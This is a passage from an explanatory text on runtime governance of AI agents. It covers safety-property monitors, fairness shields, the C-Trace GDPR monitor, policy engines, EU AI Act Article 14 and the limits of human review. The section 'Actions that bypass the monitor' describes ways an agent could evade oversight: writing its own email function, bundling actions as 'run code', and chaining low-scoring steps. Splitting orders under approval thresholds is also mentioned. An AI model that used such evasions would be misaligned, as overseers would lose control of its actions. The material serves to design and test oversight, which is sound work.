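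The reply also depends on who agreed. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, imagine a western European company that asks local service workers how a robot receptionist should behave. The workers say the robot should ask visitors to uncover their faces, as people there commonly expect, and it then offends Muslim women whose religious dress the workers never considered. Another robot might refuse commands that contain swearing, which imposes its designers' manners on users who never agreed to them. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful participants and neglect marginalised people and future generations.

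ALMI's developers chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Consulting them was better than guessing, but a patient in Leeds might not accept the same rule on refusing help. Aler Tubella and colleagues want organisations to document how they identified the values and how they decided who would take part. This record can't make the group representative, but it lets outsiders see whose views are missing. An outsider who objects may still have nowhere to complain. Ms Reid can demand a review of her housing decision because a statute gives her that right, but a visitor who objects to a robot's manners can get a review only if the robot's operator has set up a process for it.

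## Checking an AI agent's actions while it runs

A review can correct a decision that somebody notices and disputes. An AI agent may take hundreds of small actions before anybody looks at them. Suppose Harrowmere does give an agent the job of keeping its housing register up to date, including closing the files of people who don't answer its letters. The council sets three rules for it:

- *Waiting:* the agent must not close a file until 28 days after it wrote to the applicant.
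- *Email:* the agent must not email anyone outside the council once it has opened medical evidence.
- *Equal rates:* the agent must close files at similar rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants.

A runtime monitor that checks each action before it takes effect can enforce the rules on waiting and email, but the rule on equal rates is much harder to enforce this way.

### Rules whose breach shows at a definite step

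The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such monitors long before AI agents existed. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered programs that watch another program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor receives the steps of one run up to the present. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it might have done instead. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Write `p(s)` for "run s complies":

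```
one run at a time   the system complies if every run s satisfies p(s)
no repair           if a partial run t fails p,
                    then every continuation of t fails p
definite step       if a run s fails p,
                    then for some number i, its first i steps fail p
```

Computer scientists call a rule of this type a *safety property*. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Harrowmere's email rule has the same form, and its monitor needs to remember only one fact:

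| Evidence opened yet? | Next action | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| no | open medical evidence | allow, and remember it |
| no | anything else | allow |
| yes | email someone outside the council | stop |
| yes | anything else | allow |

Duties to act are harder to enforce than prohibitions. When a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except provide it, but can't make the seller provide it. Adding a deadline establishes when the duty is violated, but halting a program doesn't stop the deadline from passing. For example, the GDPR sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, and a monitor that can only halt the council's software can't prevent the council from missing it.

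Later work therefore examines what a monitor can control. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) separates actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) adds actions a monitor can cause, such as deleting a record through a command the database accepts. If Harrowmere's software could send a breach notice on command, a monitor could make it send one in the 71st hour.

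Schneider also points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule enforces the original rule too. This lets an encoder err on the side of caution, but the stricter rule can block actions that the original allows. For example, the email rule above stops the agent from replying to the applicant who sent the medical letter. A monitor that stopped every action would prevent every breach, but it would also prevent the agent from doing any work.

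### Why group fairness fails the test

Suppose the agent has closed the files of 12 out of 200 disabled applicants (6%) and 20 out of 500 others (4%). No single closure broke the rule on equal rates, and the next hundred decisions could bring the two rates together. If the rule concerns the agent's long-run rates, no partial run can show whether the agent complies. If it concerns the agent's underlying tendency, even a complete run can't show this, since an unbiased agent can produce unequal rates by chance. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) explains that checking such fairness takes statistics, which monitors built from finite tables of states, like the one above, can't do.

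A council can avoid this problem by changing the rule. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes two companies that bid equally for advertising slots, so each should get half of them. Suppose each company's share must stay between 40% and 60% after an initial period. Company A has had 40 of the first 100 slots, and the next is about to go to company B. That would leave A with 40 out of 101, just below 40%, so a program called a *shield* overrides the decision and gives the slot to A. The limit on the running share is a safety property, because a breach can be detected as soon as the share leaves the range.

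This shield could let A stay near 40% forever, so it doesn't guarantee an equal split in the long run. Cano and colleagues' own version overrides decisions at random, more often as the share moves further from its target. It keeps the running share within the range with high probability and brings the long-run share to the target, if the engineer sets it up suitably.

An earlier paper, *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024), deals with fixed batches of decisions. For example, a company in a bilingual country is hiring a customer service team, and the numbers of speakers of each language may differ by at most 10% of the team. The shield overrides the hiring model when necessary to meet this limit, while keeping the expected penalty for its changes as low as possible.

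A monitor can enforce some versions of group fairness, but it does this by changing one person's result because of other people's results. That may be acceptable for advertising slots, but on Harrowmere's register, a shield could close Costa's file just because the agent had closed too few files in her group. The council would do better to compare closure rates every month and look for the cause of any difference.

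### Koch's test for runtime rules

A rule can be a safety property and still make a poor runtime check. "Never send an insulting email" is broken at a definite moment, but a program can't reliably tell whether an email is insulting. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes a method for deciding which norms to check before an action and which to handle elsewhere. Koch starts from management standards for AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which set goals for an organisation but don't give rules that software can run.

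The method first rewrites each goal as a record with seven parts. In Koch's example, a company uses an agent to compare quotes and draft purchase orders, and only approved vendors may receive an order:

```
actor          the procurement agent
action         create a purchase order
resource       the vendor record
precondition   the vendor is on the approved list
decision       allow or deny
evidence       a signed record of the decision
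owner          the procurement department
```

The decision can also be to escalate the action, rewrite it or only log it. The last two parts don't change what the agent may do, but an auditor can use them to learn what to look for and whom to ask.

Next comes a rubric with six criteria. Koch rates the vendor rule "high" for runtime enforceability and gives "low" to another requirement, that the ranking of suppliers should be fair, explainable and contestable. Koch publishes only these overall ratings, so the answers to each question below are a reconstruction:

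| Question | Approved vendors only | Fair ranking of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Must somebody prevent the harm in advance? | Yes, an order commits the company | Less often, since unfairness shows over many rankings |
| Can software observe the relevant facts beforehand? | Yes, the vendor's number and the list | Only some of them |
| Is the rule precise? | Yes | No |
| Does it need much human judgment? | No | Yes |
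| Are mistakes hard to undo? | Often | Less often, since staff can redo a ranking |
| Will the record show clearly whether the rule worked? | Yes | No |

The vendor rule becomes a check that runs before each order. Fair ranking is left to the people who design the ranking, periodic audits and human review of unusual cases. Koch's remaining examples, including a requirement for human approval of large purchases, fall between these two or close to the vendor rule. Koch also advises limiting the agent's tools first. A vendor list is far easier to enforce if the agent has no other way to spend money.

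The method is an untested proposal. Koch describes the work as a position and a method, relies on public summaries of the ISO standards rather than their clauses, and leaves validation on real agents to future work. Two people might also rate the same rule differently. Still, the rubric would have helped with Harrowmere's three rules. The waiting and email rules would score well, and the equal-rates rule would go to the monthly comparison.

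### Four GDPR rules in C-Trace

In the examples so far, the monitor receives structured facts such as a vendor's number. Agents that talk to customers produce free text, which has to be turned into facts before a rule can apply to it. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor, C-Trace, that does this for four GDPR principles.

Their main example is Shopper, an agent for an online shop. It can look up customers, take orders, issue refunds and send emails. The shop gives the monitor a policy that declares three purposes, the data that each one needs, and the tools that serve it:

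| Purpose | Data needed | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| support | email address, order number | look up a customer, issue a refund, send a service notice |
| sales | email address, order number | place an order |
| marketing | email address | send a marketing email |

C-Trace sits between the agent and its tools. It handles each event as follows:

1. It records the event as one of six types: a user's message, the agent's message, a tool call, a tool's result, a consent or an erasure.
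2. A program called an *extractor* labels the event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address or a date of birth.
3. The monitor adds the event's purposes, using the policy's list of tools and any other purpose that the request names.
4. It adds the event to the trace and evaluates four formulas on everything recorded so far.
5. It lets the event through, removes unnecessary data and checks again, or blocks it.

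In the formulas, `e[i]` is event number i, `data(e[i])` is its set of data categories, and `purposes(e[i])` is its set of purposes. Kahani and colleagues write them in logical symbols, which translate as:

```
P1  consent
    for all i, all c in data(e[i]), all p in purposes(e[i]):
      if e[i] processes c and p is not in LegInt,
      then there is a j < i such that e[j] = Consent(p)

P2  purpose limitation
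    for all i, all p in purposes(e[i]):  p is in Declared

P3  data minimisation
    for all i:  if e[i] is a tool call, then every c in data(e[i])
      is in necessary(p) for at least one p in purposes(e[i])

P4  right to erasure
    for all i and all j > i:
      if e[i] = Erasure(s), then e[j] does not disclose s
```

P1 requires prior consent for every purpose except those on the list `LegInt` (legitimate interests). P2 limits the agent to the purposes in the shop's policy. P3 allows a tool call to carry only the data needed for one of its purposes. P4 forbids the agent to disclose anything that identifies a person, `s`, after that person's data has been erased. All four are safety properties because a breach can be detected at the event that causes it and no later event can undo it.

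### A marketing email without consent

A customer has asked Shopper about an order, and the conversation has produced seven events. In event 8, she says she agreed to marketing yesterday and wants to sign up. The agent treats her claim as true and tries to send a marketing email, which becomes event 9.

The extractor labels the call with "email address", and the policy gives the call's purpose as "marketing". P2 holds because the shop has declared marketing as a purpose. P3 holds because marketing needs an email address, and P4 holds because nobody has asked for erasure. But marketing is not in `LegInt`, so P1 requires consent for marketing somewhere in events 1 to 8, and there is none. The monitor blocks the email and logs the formula, the event number, the data category and the decision.

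The customer's claim doesn't count as consent because event 8 has the type "user's message". Only the shop's own consent system, such as an opt-in form or a register of consents, can create an event of the type "consent". Otherwise anyone could unlock the marketing tool by claiming to have agreed. Article 7(1) of the GDPR supports this rule by requiring a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. A customer's later remark that she agreed would be weak evidence. If she did opt in, the shop has to send the monitor its record of her consent, or the monitor will block a lawful email.

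Unlike a consent event, an erasure event in C-Trace requires only a clear request in the conversation. This difference mostly protects customers, because recording consent by mistake exposes someone's data, whereas recording an erasure by mistake withholds it.

### How well the monitor worked

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents. For each, they ran 400 conversations designed to provoke a violation and 100 harmless ones, half of which looked suspicious. All four agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old language model, which they configured never to refuse a request so that refusals could not improve the monitor's results.

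Without a monitor, three of the four agents proceeded despite missing consent in every conversation of at least one test set. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that detects personal data in single messages, barely reduced these violations because it can't check whether a customer consented in an earlier message.

With perfect extraction, C-Trace caught every violation and raised no false alarms. Kahani and colleagues note that the monitor detects every violation by construction when all the labels are right. This result confirms that the formulas run as intended, but the tests with deliberate labelling errors are a better guide to real use. In one, the extractor missed each data category 10% of the time. In another, it added absent categories at the same rate.

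| Agent | Legal basis | Violations let through, worst of the four rules (10% of labels missing) | False alarms (10% extra labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper, retail | consent | 5% | 16% |
| Airline, customer service | consent | 7% | 8% |
| MedAgent, medical records | explicit consent | 12% | 2% |
| FinAssist, bank identity checks | legal obligation | 10% | 0% |

When the extractor missed half of the labels, up to 60% of violations got through. No purpose limitation violations got through in any test, because P2 depends on the purpose of a call, which the tests never altered. Real extractors also fail in ways that random errors don't reproduce, such as when a customer switches language. Kahani and colleagues recommend blocking actions whose data categories are unclear. This would reduce missed violations but probably add to the false alarms, which 16% of harmless conversations already trigger.

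The results also depend on one reading of the GDPR. A separate program decided whether each attack had succeeded, but it used the same traces and the same shop policy as the monitor. As a check, Kahani and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the text of the relevant GDPR articles and 251 of the violations. It classified 88% of them as violations, but only 71% of those that concerned consent. Some of the disagreement was about when a company needs consent at all, a legal question that no extractor can resolve.

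### What the formulas leave out

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, unless the person's own interests or rights override it. Somebody has to weigh the two sides, with particular care if the person is a child. C-Trace reduces all of this to the label `LegInt`. Whoever writes Shopper's policy puts "support" on the list once, and the monitor then exempts every support request from P1, even if the customer is 12.

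The law also allows data use on grounds other than consent and legitimate interest, such as when a shop needs the data to fulfil a contract. Taken literally, P1 makes Shopper obtain consent before placing an order that the customer has just asked for, unless somebody also labels "sales" as a legitimate interest. The program would then allow the order for the wrong legal reason, which could mislead an auditor who relied on the label.

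P1 has no condition for withdrawn consent either. Under Article 7(3), people can withdraw consent at any time, but P1 requires only a consent event earlier in the trace, so consent that has since been withdrawn still satisfies the formula. An encoder could fix this by requiring that no withdrawal has followed the consent event.

P4 leaves out the exceptions to the right to erasure. Under Article 17(3), a company may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, among other grounds. If a customer asks for erasure and the shop must later report her purchase to the tax office, P4 blocks the report. Kahani and colleagues say that an engineer can add such exceptions to the policy purpose by purpose, so the monitor can apply only those that someone has written by hand. P4 also covers only disclosure. A shop that kept her data for ten years without disclosing it would satisfy the formula,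 although the right to erasure is a right to have data deleted.

Errors of this type can survive expert review. Hublet and colleagues translated the DAPRECO formulas for the GDPR into a logic of time that a monitor can enforce. One formula encodes the duty in Article 7(1) to be able to demonstrate consent, and legal experts had already validated it. The translation revealed that the duty applied only if the person consented at the same moment as the company processed the data. People normally consent first, so the formula would almost never have applied. Hublet and colleagues fixed it by adding the operator `ONCE`, which means "at some time up to now":

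```
before   processing(x) and consent(x)        =>  able to demonstrate
after    processing(x) and ONCE consent(x)   =>  able to demonstrate
```

They blame the undocumented terms and DAPRECO's complicated way of representing time, which they think even the experts found hard to use. Their own study involved no legal experts, so it is stronger evidence that their notation exposes mistakes about time than that the corrected formulas match the law.

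### Scoring each step in context

C-Trace gives yes-or-no answers about one conversation. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled *Policies on Paths*, propose a more general framework for all the agents in an organisation. Each policy is a function that gives the probability that the next action would violate it:

```
π(A, P, s, Σ)  =  a number from 0 to 1

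A   the agent's identity, with its registered purpose and owner
P   the path: the steps it has taken so far
s   the action it proposes to take next
Σ   facts that the organisation records across all its agents
```

One of their policies concerns data leaks. The organisation rates each data source for sensitivity. An email to an outsider is then scored by taking the highest rating among the sources the agent has accessed so far and dividing it by the top of the scale. Suppose Harrowmere rates medical letters 4 out of 5 and lists of preferred areas 1 out of 5. If the agent has read only the area lists, its email scores 0.2, but the same email scores 0.8 if the agent has also opened a medical letter.

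The organisation's shared facts, Σ, matter when several agents are involved. In a bank, one agent may advise on a confidential merger while another trades shares, and the law or the bank's rules require the two to be kept apart. If the advisory agent delegates a task to the trading agent, each agent's steps may look harmless on their own. A policy can detect the breach only if the bank records which agent has had access to which side's data.

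Kaptein and colleagues use the same function to describe more familiar controls. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so an agent allowed to read records and send email has the permissions it needs to leak those records. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes some paths less likely, but it doesn't evaluate anything and can't stop an action.

The framework combines the scores of all policies into one:

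```
v  =  1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)
```

If the policy on leaks gives 0.8 and another gives 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system then allows the action, pauses it for a hint or human approval, or blocks it, depending on thresholds the organisation chooses. Kaptein and colleagues warn that small concerns add up quickly. For example, ten policies that each give 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also assumes that the policies' risks are independent, so it double-counts a danger that two policies both measure.

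Each policy must give the same score for the same inputs, so that an auditor can recompute a decision later. But a score of 0.8 is a probability only if about 80% of the actions with that score are violations, and nobody has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to check this. Most of the paper's example policies need no calibration because they give only 0 or 1. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built a system on the framework and treats the scores as severity ratings. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

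The framework's stated aim is to get as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping expected violations within a fixed budget. Safety doesn't always reduce usefulness, although this aim suggests that it does. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which fixed checks before each action made agents both safer and more successful. Some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the records that the agent needed to finish its task.

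### Policy engines

Organisations don't have to write the checking software themselves. A *policy engine* is a program that receives a description of a proposed action, applies a file of rules and returns a decision. Two common choices are Open Policy Agent (OPA), whose rules are written in a language called Rego, and Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services. For Harrowmere's rule on waiting, an exchange with such an engine might amount to this:

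```
input     action: close_file      applicant: 20711
          days_since_letter: 12   reply_received: no

rule      allow close_file  if  days_since_letter >= 28
                            and reply_received = no

decision  deny
```

The rules are kept outside both the agent and its prompt, so the agent's arguments can't stop the engine from applying them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of external engines over systems that give a language model a rule and rely on the model to follow it.

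Cedar also denies any action that no rule permits, as *Tether* (2026) notes. If the council forgets to write a rule about deleting files, the agent can't delete any. Wiles chose the same default for Fluffy's taser.

OPA has no memory of earlier actions. In the example, other software has to find the date of the letter, work out that 12 days have passed and send OPA that number. Kahani and colleagues therefore kept the trace in their own monitor. They also wrote the same four formulas in Rego, so that an outside auditor can check a stored trace with OPA, which is standard software. The monitor and the Rego version gave identical verdicts on all 720 test traces.

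Newer systems add memory to the policy engine or build around it. Dogwood adds conditions on past events to rules derived from Cedar, though *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) reports that Dogwood's published interpreter is not intended for production. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) can leave permissions to OPA or Cedar and adds checks on the evidence for an action, escalation as a third possible result, and the ability to replay a decision. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* argues that flat lists of rules are too limited for groups of agents and favours a language with explicit duties and permissions.

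### Actions that bypass the monitor

An engine can check only the actions that reach it. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if the encoder has found every way to send one, including ways hidden deep inside the system. He also required that the monitored program be unable to tamper with the monitor.

Both requirements are hard to meet for an agent that can write and run code. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the organisation's monitored email tool. A script can also contain many actions but reach the monitor as a single step called "run code". The simplest precaution is not to let the agent run code, which Harrowmere's register agent does not need to do. If an agent must run code, engineers can confine the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment, and have the monitor check each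 request the code makes to anything outside it.

Kaptein and colleagues also assumed that agents don't plan ways to evade the monitor. They called this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026 but fragile, since an agent that remembered its past scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

An agent can defeat the purpose of a rule without planning to. Harrowmere's agent might write to an address that an applicant left two years ago, wait 28 days, receive no reply and close her file. The monitor allows every step because the encoded rule doesn't check whether the letter could have reached her. The council can add a condition that somebody has confirmed the address within the past year, but first a person has to notice that applicants are losing their places without having received a letter.

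## Human approval and intervention

A runtime monitor can escalate an action that it can't settle, but this protects people only if a capable person considers the case in time. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. Harrowmere is in England, so the Act doesn't bind it, but the council could still adopt the same requirement.

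### What Article 14 requires

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, who develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

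- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

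The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments from July 2026, postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products. Guidance that predates the amendments still gives August 2026 as the start date.

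### A purchase order that waits for approval

An engineer can't program "effectively overseen" directly. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a design for AI agents that turns such duties into runtime checks, and works through Article 14 for an agent that buys goods for a company. The translation starts from the overseer's power to override or reverse the system's output. The company then decides what this means for purchasing: large orders wait until a person has approved, refused or changed them. An engineer writes that decision as a condition, adds the response, and connects it to the agent's software. Slightly simplified, the result is:

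```
source      AI Act, Article 14
type        escalation
condition   tool = create_purchase_order  and  amount >= 50000
checked     before the action
response    hold the order for up to 600 seconds
            refuse it if nobody answers
```

Most of this procedure doesn't come from the law:

| Part of the procedure | Origin |
|---|---|
| A person can override or reverse the agent's output | Article 14 |
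| Large orders need approval before they go out | The deployer's reading of Article 14 |
| "Large" means €50,000 or more | The deployer |
| The reviewer has 600 seconds | The deployer |
| Silence counts as refusal | The deployer, following Besanson's design |
| Purchasing managers do the reviewing | The deployer |

Besanson says that the deployer should choose the amount and the time limit with lawyers and the relevant business owner, and that legal scholars dispute how to turn the Act's text into an operational duty. It's doubtful that Article 14 would cover this agent, because ordinary company purchasing isn't among the Annex III categories that Besanson lists. An auditor who sees "source: Article 14" in the record should therefore not conclude that the Act requires a €50,000 threshold.

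The encoding also has some common small gaps. In Besanson's prose, orders "above" the threshold need approval, but the code also requires it for an order of exactly €50,000. The condition applies to each order separately, so two orders of €30,000 to the same supplier go through without review. A separate rule slows the agent down when its spending over 24 hours reaches €475,000, but that limit is far too high to catch them. If a manager refuses an order, the agent makes a new plan, which might be an order for €49,000. If the manager changes the order instead, the software rechecks it before sending it.

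The order goes to a group of purchasing managers rather than to one named person. This makes a reply more likely, but each manager may assume that a colleague will deal with it. The group works from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays. Outside those hours, the software tries to reach an emergency contact and refuses the order if nobody is available.

Besanson argues that the opposite default, approving whatever nobody has reviewed, would remove oversight when reviewers are busiest. This is convincing for purchases, because a company can usually place the order the next morning. But when the care robot must call for help after a fall, refusing by default would leave the patient on the floor. Harrowmere's software holds back a list until a caseworker has dealt with it, so a long delay keeps a flat empty and a family in a hostel. The deployer therefore has to consider who would be harmed by inaction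 before choosing a default.

### The case for human review

Many organisations assume that an AI system is safe to use as long as a person reviews its doubtful decisions. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system's serious errors are among the cases that reach a reviewer.
2. The reviewer can recognise an error.
3. The reviewer has enough time.
4. The reviewer has the authority to correct it.
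5. The reviewer will use that authority.

So human review stops the serious errors.

All five have to hold for the same case. Suppose 60% of a system's serious errors reach a reviewer, and reviewers recognise 70% of those and correct 90% of the ones they recognise. Review then corrects 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 38%, of the serious errors, although none of the three rates looks alarming alone.

The encoded rules determine which cases reach a reviewer. Harrowmere's agent closed a file after writing to an old address, and because no rule flagged the file, even an attentive caseworker could not have stopped it. Checking a random sample of the cases that the system didn't escalate would give the council some chance of finding such errors.

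Reviewers may well fail to recognise errors. Most of the law students who were willing to certify the Catala code had missed its error, and Wiles overlooked faulty translations in his own test. These were small, informal exercises in reading code, so they can't show how often a caseworker would miss errors when reviewing housing decisions. But the caseworker may have a harder task, because a score of 31 comes with no code to read, and she can judge it only by going back to the applicant's file and working out the right band herself.

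Blycha and colleagues cite two related difficulties with human oversight. Zhu and colleagues found that it is hardest to scale up when a task is easy to perform but hard to verify. Crootof, Kaminski and Price find it somewhat circular to ask people to monitor systems that organisations introduced because they were supposed to outperform people. This objection is weaker where the reviewer has information the system lacks, such as that a hostel closed last week.

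Authority is the easiest premise to secure on paper, since a deployer can write it into a job description. But a reviewer who can change a decision may not be able to change the system that produced it. A Harrowmere caseworker can move Ms Reid to Band B, but can't correct the definition of "homeless" that put her in the wrong band. The tribunals that heard Robodebt appeals were in the same position. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same error needs a way to have the rule changed, or at least suspended.

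It can also be unclear whether an approval counts legally. Salesforce has connected a runtime for AI agents to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so that a team member can use a chat to approve an agent's request for more permissions. Blycha and colleagues accept this for low-risk actions within one organisation. For riskier actions, they object that the chat doesn't establish whether the approver had the authority to agree, and that people may later edit or delete the messages while the permission stays in force.

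The last premise is that reviewers will use their authority, but automation bias makes this less likely. Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias, which is a weak remedy if the screen, the workload and the manager all encourage agreement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the deployer sets each reviewer's caseload, even if the provider has put a warning in the manual.

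Small details of a form can affect whether people accept a model's output. At Harrowmere, a caseworker who changes the model's band has to enter a reason, whereas one who accepts it would only have to click, so tired caseworkers will tend to accept it. The council could require a reason either way, or have the caseworker choose a band before seeing the model's.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues more broadly that people generally cannot do what such policies ask, and that the policies then make faulty systems look legitimate. Green would require agencies to have evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

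*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to gather that evidence, ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that there is an override button and that staff have attended the training. To find out whether staff catch errors, Harrowmere would have to add cases with known errors to the caseworkers' queue and count how many they correct. A council could do this on a small scale without hiring a laboratory, provided it removes the test cases before anyone receives an offer.

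### Thirty hours of review a day

Whether reviewers have enough time is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, escalates 3% of them, and that each review takes six minutes:

```
10,000 × 3%        =    300 cases
300 × 6 minutes    =  1,800 minutes  =  30 hours
```

Four people who each review for eight hours supply 32 hours, which looks like enough if nobody takes a break. It isn't, because cases don't arrive at even intervals. Besanson uses a standard queueing formula in which cases arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others. Applied to 300 cases over an eight-hour day, with the 600-second limit from the purchasing example, the formula gives:

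| Reviewers | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait before a review starts | Cases still undecided after 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 21 minutes | 73% |
| 5 | 75% | 2.2 minutes | 31% |
| 6 | 63% | 0.6 minutes | 22% |

A fifth reviewer cuts the average wait by almost 90%. Besanson's test for a workable system compares that wait with the time limit, and a system with five reviewers passes easily. But the test leaves out the time the review itself takes, and under the purchasing rule the software would refuse every case in the last column. The column somewhat overstates the problem, because each refused case leaves the queue and shortens the wait for the rest. Real review times also probably vary less than the formula assumes. Even so, a ten-minute limit leaves little time for waiting when the review takes about six minutes.

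The 3% escalation rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. In Besanson's simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, about 27 orders (close to 3%) exceeded €50,000. But a second rule also escalated orders from first-time suppliers, which brought the total to about 160 orders, or 16%. At that rate, 10,000 decisions a day would need 160 hours of review, or 20 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Even if a new escalation rule is sensible, someone has to calculate the total review time before turning it on.

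The simulation otherwise adds little support to the argument for human review. It used invented orders and an agent deliberately given a bad goal, and it counted escalations without measuring whether the people who received them would have made the right decision.

A deployer that can't hire more reviewers can forbid some actions outright, or give the agent a summary of the rules so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. Besanson favours the summary when the queue is overloaded, as long as the checks stay in place. The deployer can also raise the threshold, but then the amount of oversight depends on its staffing budget. The worst option is to keep the threshold and allow two minutes for each case. This reduces the total review time to a manageable ten hours a day, but reviewers have little time to consider the 300 cases that the log records as approved by a human.

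### Judgment written in advance

Adding reviewers isn't enough when an agent completes its transactions within milliseconds. Blycha and colleagues quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines could act so fast and irrevocably that their users would lack the information to intervene before the action was complete. Blycha and colleagues propose that the responsible person make the decision earlier, when drafting the agent's instructions.

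Under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), the responsible person approves a legal document that contains both ordinary legal terms and clauses that a program can evaluate. A runtime monitor, called a *legal interlock*, compares each proposed act with these clauses. It then allows the act, denies it, escalates it to the responsible person, or forwards it to a central service that holds information the monitor lacks.

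In one example, an agent has authority to negotiate and buy data licences for up to 50,000 Australian dollars. It proposes a purchase for 12,000. The other organisation's monitor confirms that the agent is registered, that nobody has revoked its authority, and that the price is within the limit. It also applies the contract between the two organisations, which limits the agent's authority to buying. The purchase is still within that authority, so the monitor allows it without human approval.

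Blycha and colleagues compare the person who approves such clauses to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The investor is still responsible for the trades. An investor can state prices exactly, but the comparison works less well when the relevant facts are hard to foresee. Blycha and colleagues concede that the clauses don't constrain anything they omit. An agent could stay within its spending limit and deal only with approved companies while misleading customers to raise profits.

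They propose pairing exact clauses with a standard in ordinary language, such as a ban on misleading customers, and having a separate evaluator apply that standard. If an act satisfies the exact clause but seems to breach the standard, the monitor escalates it. Besanson would object to using a language model as the evaluator, because a check that calls another model is slower and inherits the unpredictability it is meant to limit.

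Writing judgment in advance solves the problem of time by moving the human work to the drafting stage. The drafter then has to find the errors in a rule before anyone applies it, which the law students and Wiles found hard. Blycha and colleagues admit that the results are only as good as the drafting, and that poor drafting can cause more harm than it prevents. Harrowmere's 28-day rule for closing files was one such judgment, and its drafter forgot about people who had moved.

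### When the escalation fails

Some cases will still go to a person. Blycha and colleagues cite an Australian government report on multi-agent systems, which warns that automation bias, tiredness and disengagement can wear reviewers down until they approve cases by reflex.

AULA has several defences against this. The monitor issues escalations, so the agent can't create, suppress or avoid them. An approval covers only the exact act that the reviewer saw, so the agent can't get approval for one purchase and make another. The organisation sets a permitted rate of escalation in advance, and if too many cases arrive, the system reduces what the agent may do or requires a second approver. The record also names the person who gave each approval.

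A second approver helps only if the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of errors independently, both will miss 9%. If both rely on the same misleading summary, the figure could stay close to 30%. Article 14's rule on biometric matches sensibly requires separate verification by two people, but two signatures on a form don't prove that they checked separately.

Putting a name beside each approval may make people more careful, but it may also mean that a junior employee takes the blame for a workload somebody else set. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design records approvals given without real evaluation but does not prevent them, and they treat the quality of the reviewer's thinking as outside its scope.

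They also expect to train a model on each responsible person's past decisions. The model could deny an act, narrow the agent's authority or ask for further approval, but it could never approve anything by itself. This limit is sound, but it has one weak point: when a person consistently approves a certain type of act, the model can propose changing the clauses so that such acts no longer need approval. If the person has been approving them without reading, the change would give standing permission for acts that the person never reviewed, and the same person would decide whether to approve it.

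No published results show how well any of this works. Blycha and colleagues describe their claims about preventing failures as design claims that still need a formal specification, and they list empirical validation as an open question. A simulation is under way at a supercomputing facility to compare the harm that agents cause with AULA and with existing controls. Blycha and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the results. Nooriam, where most of them work, and LexChip have filed provisional patent applications covering the architecture. They disclose this interest but also argue that economies need this kind of infrastructure, a claim that deserves independent testing. The simulation may measure how often the monitors stop a harmful act, but finding out what happens to the acts they escalate would require a test with real reviewers and a real backlog.

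## Casework, reasons and appeals alongside the system

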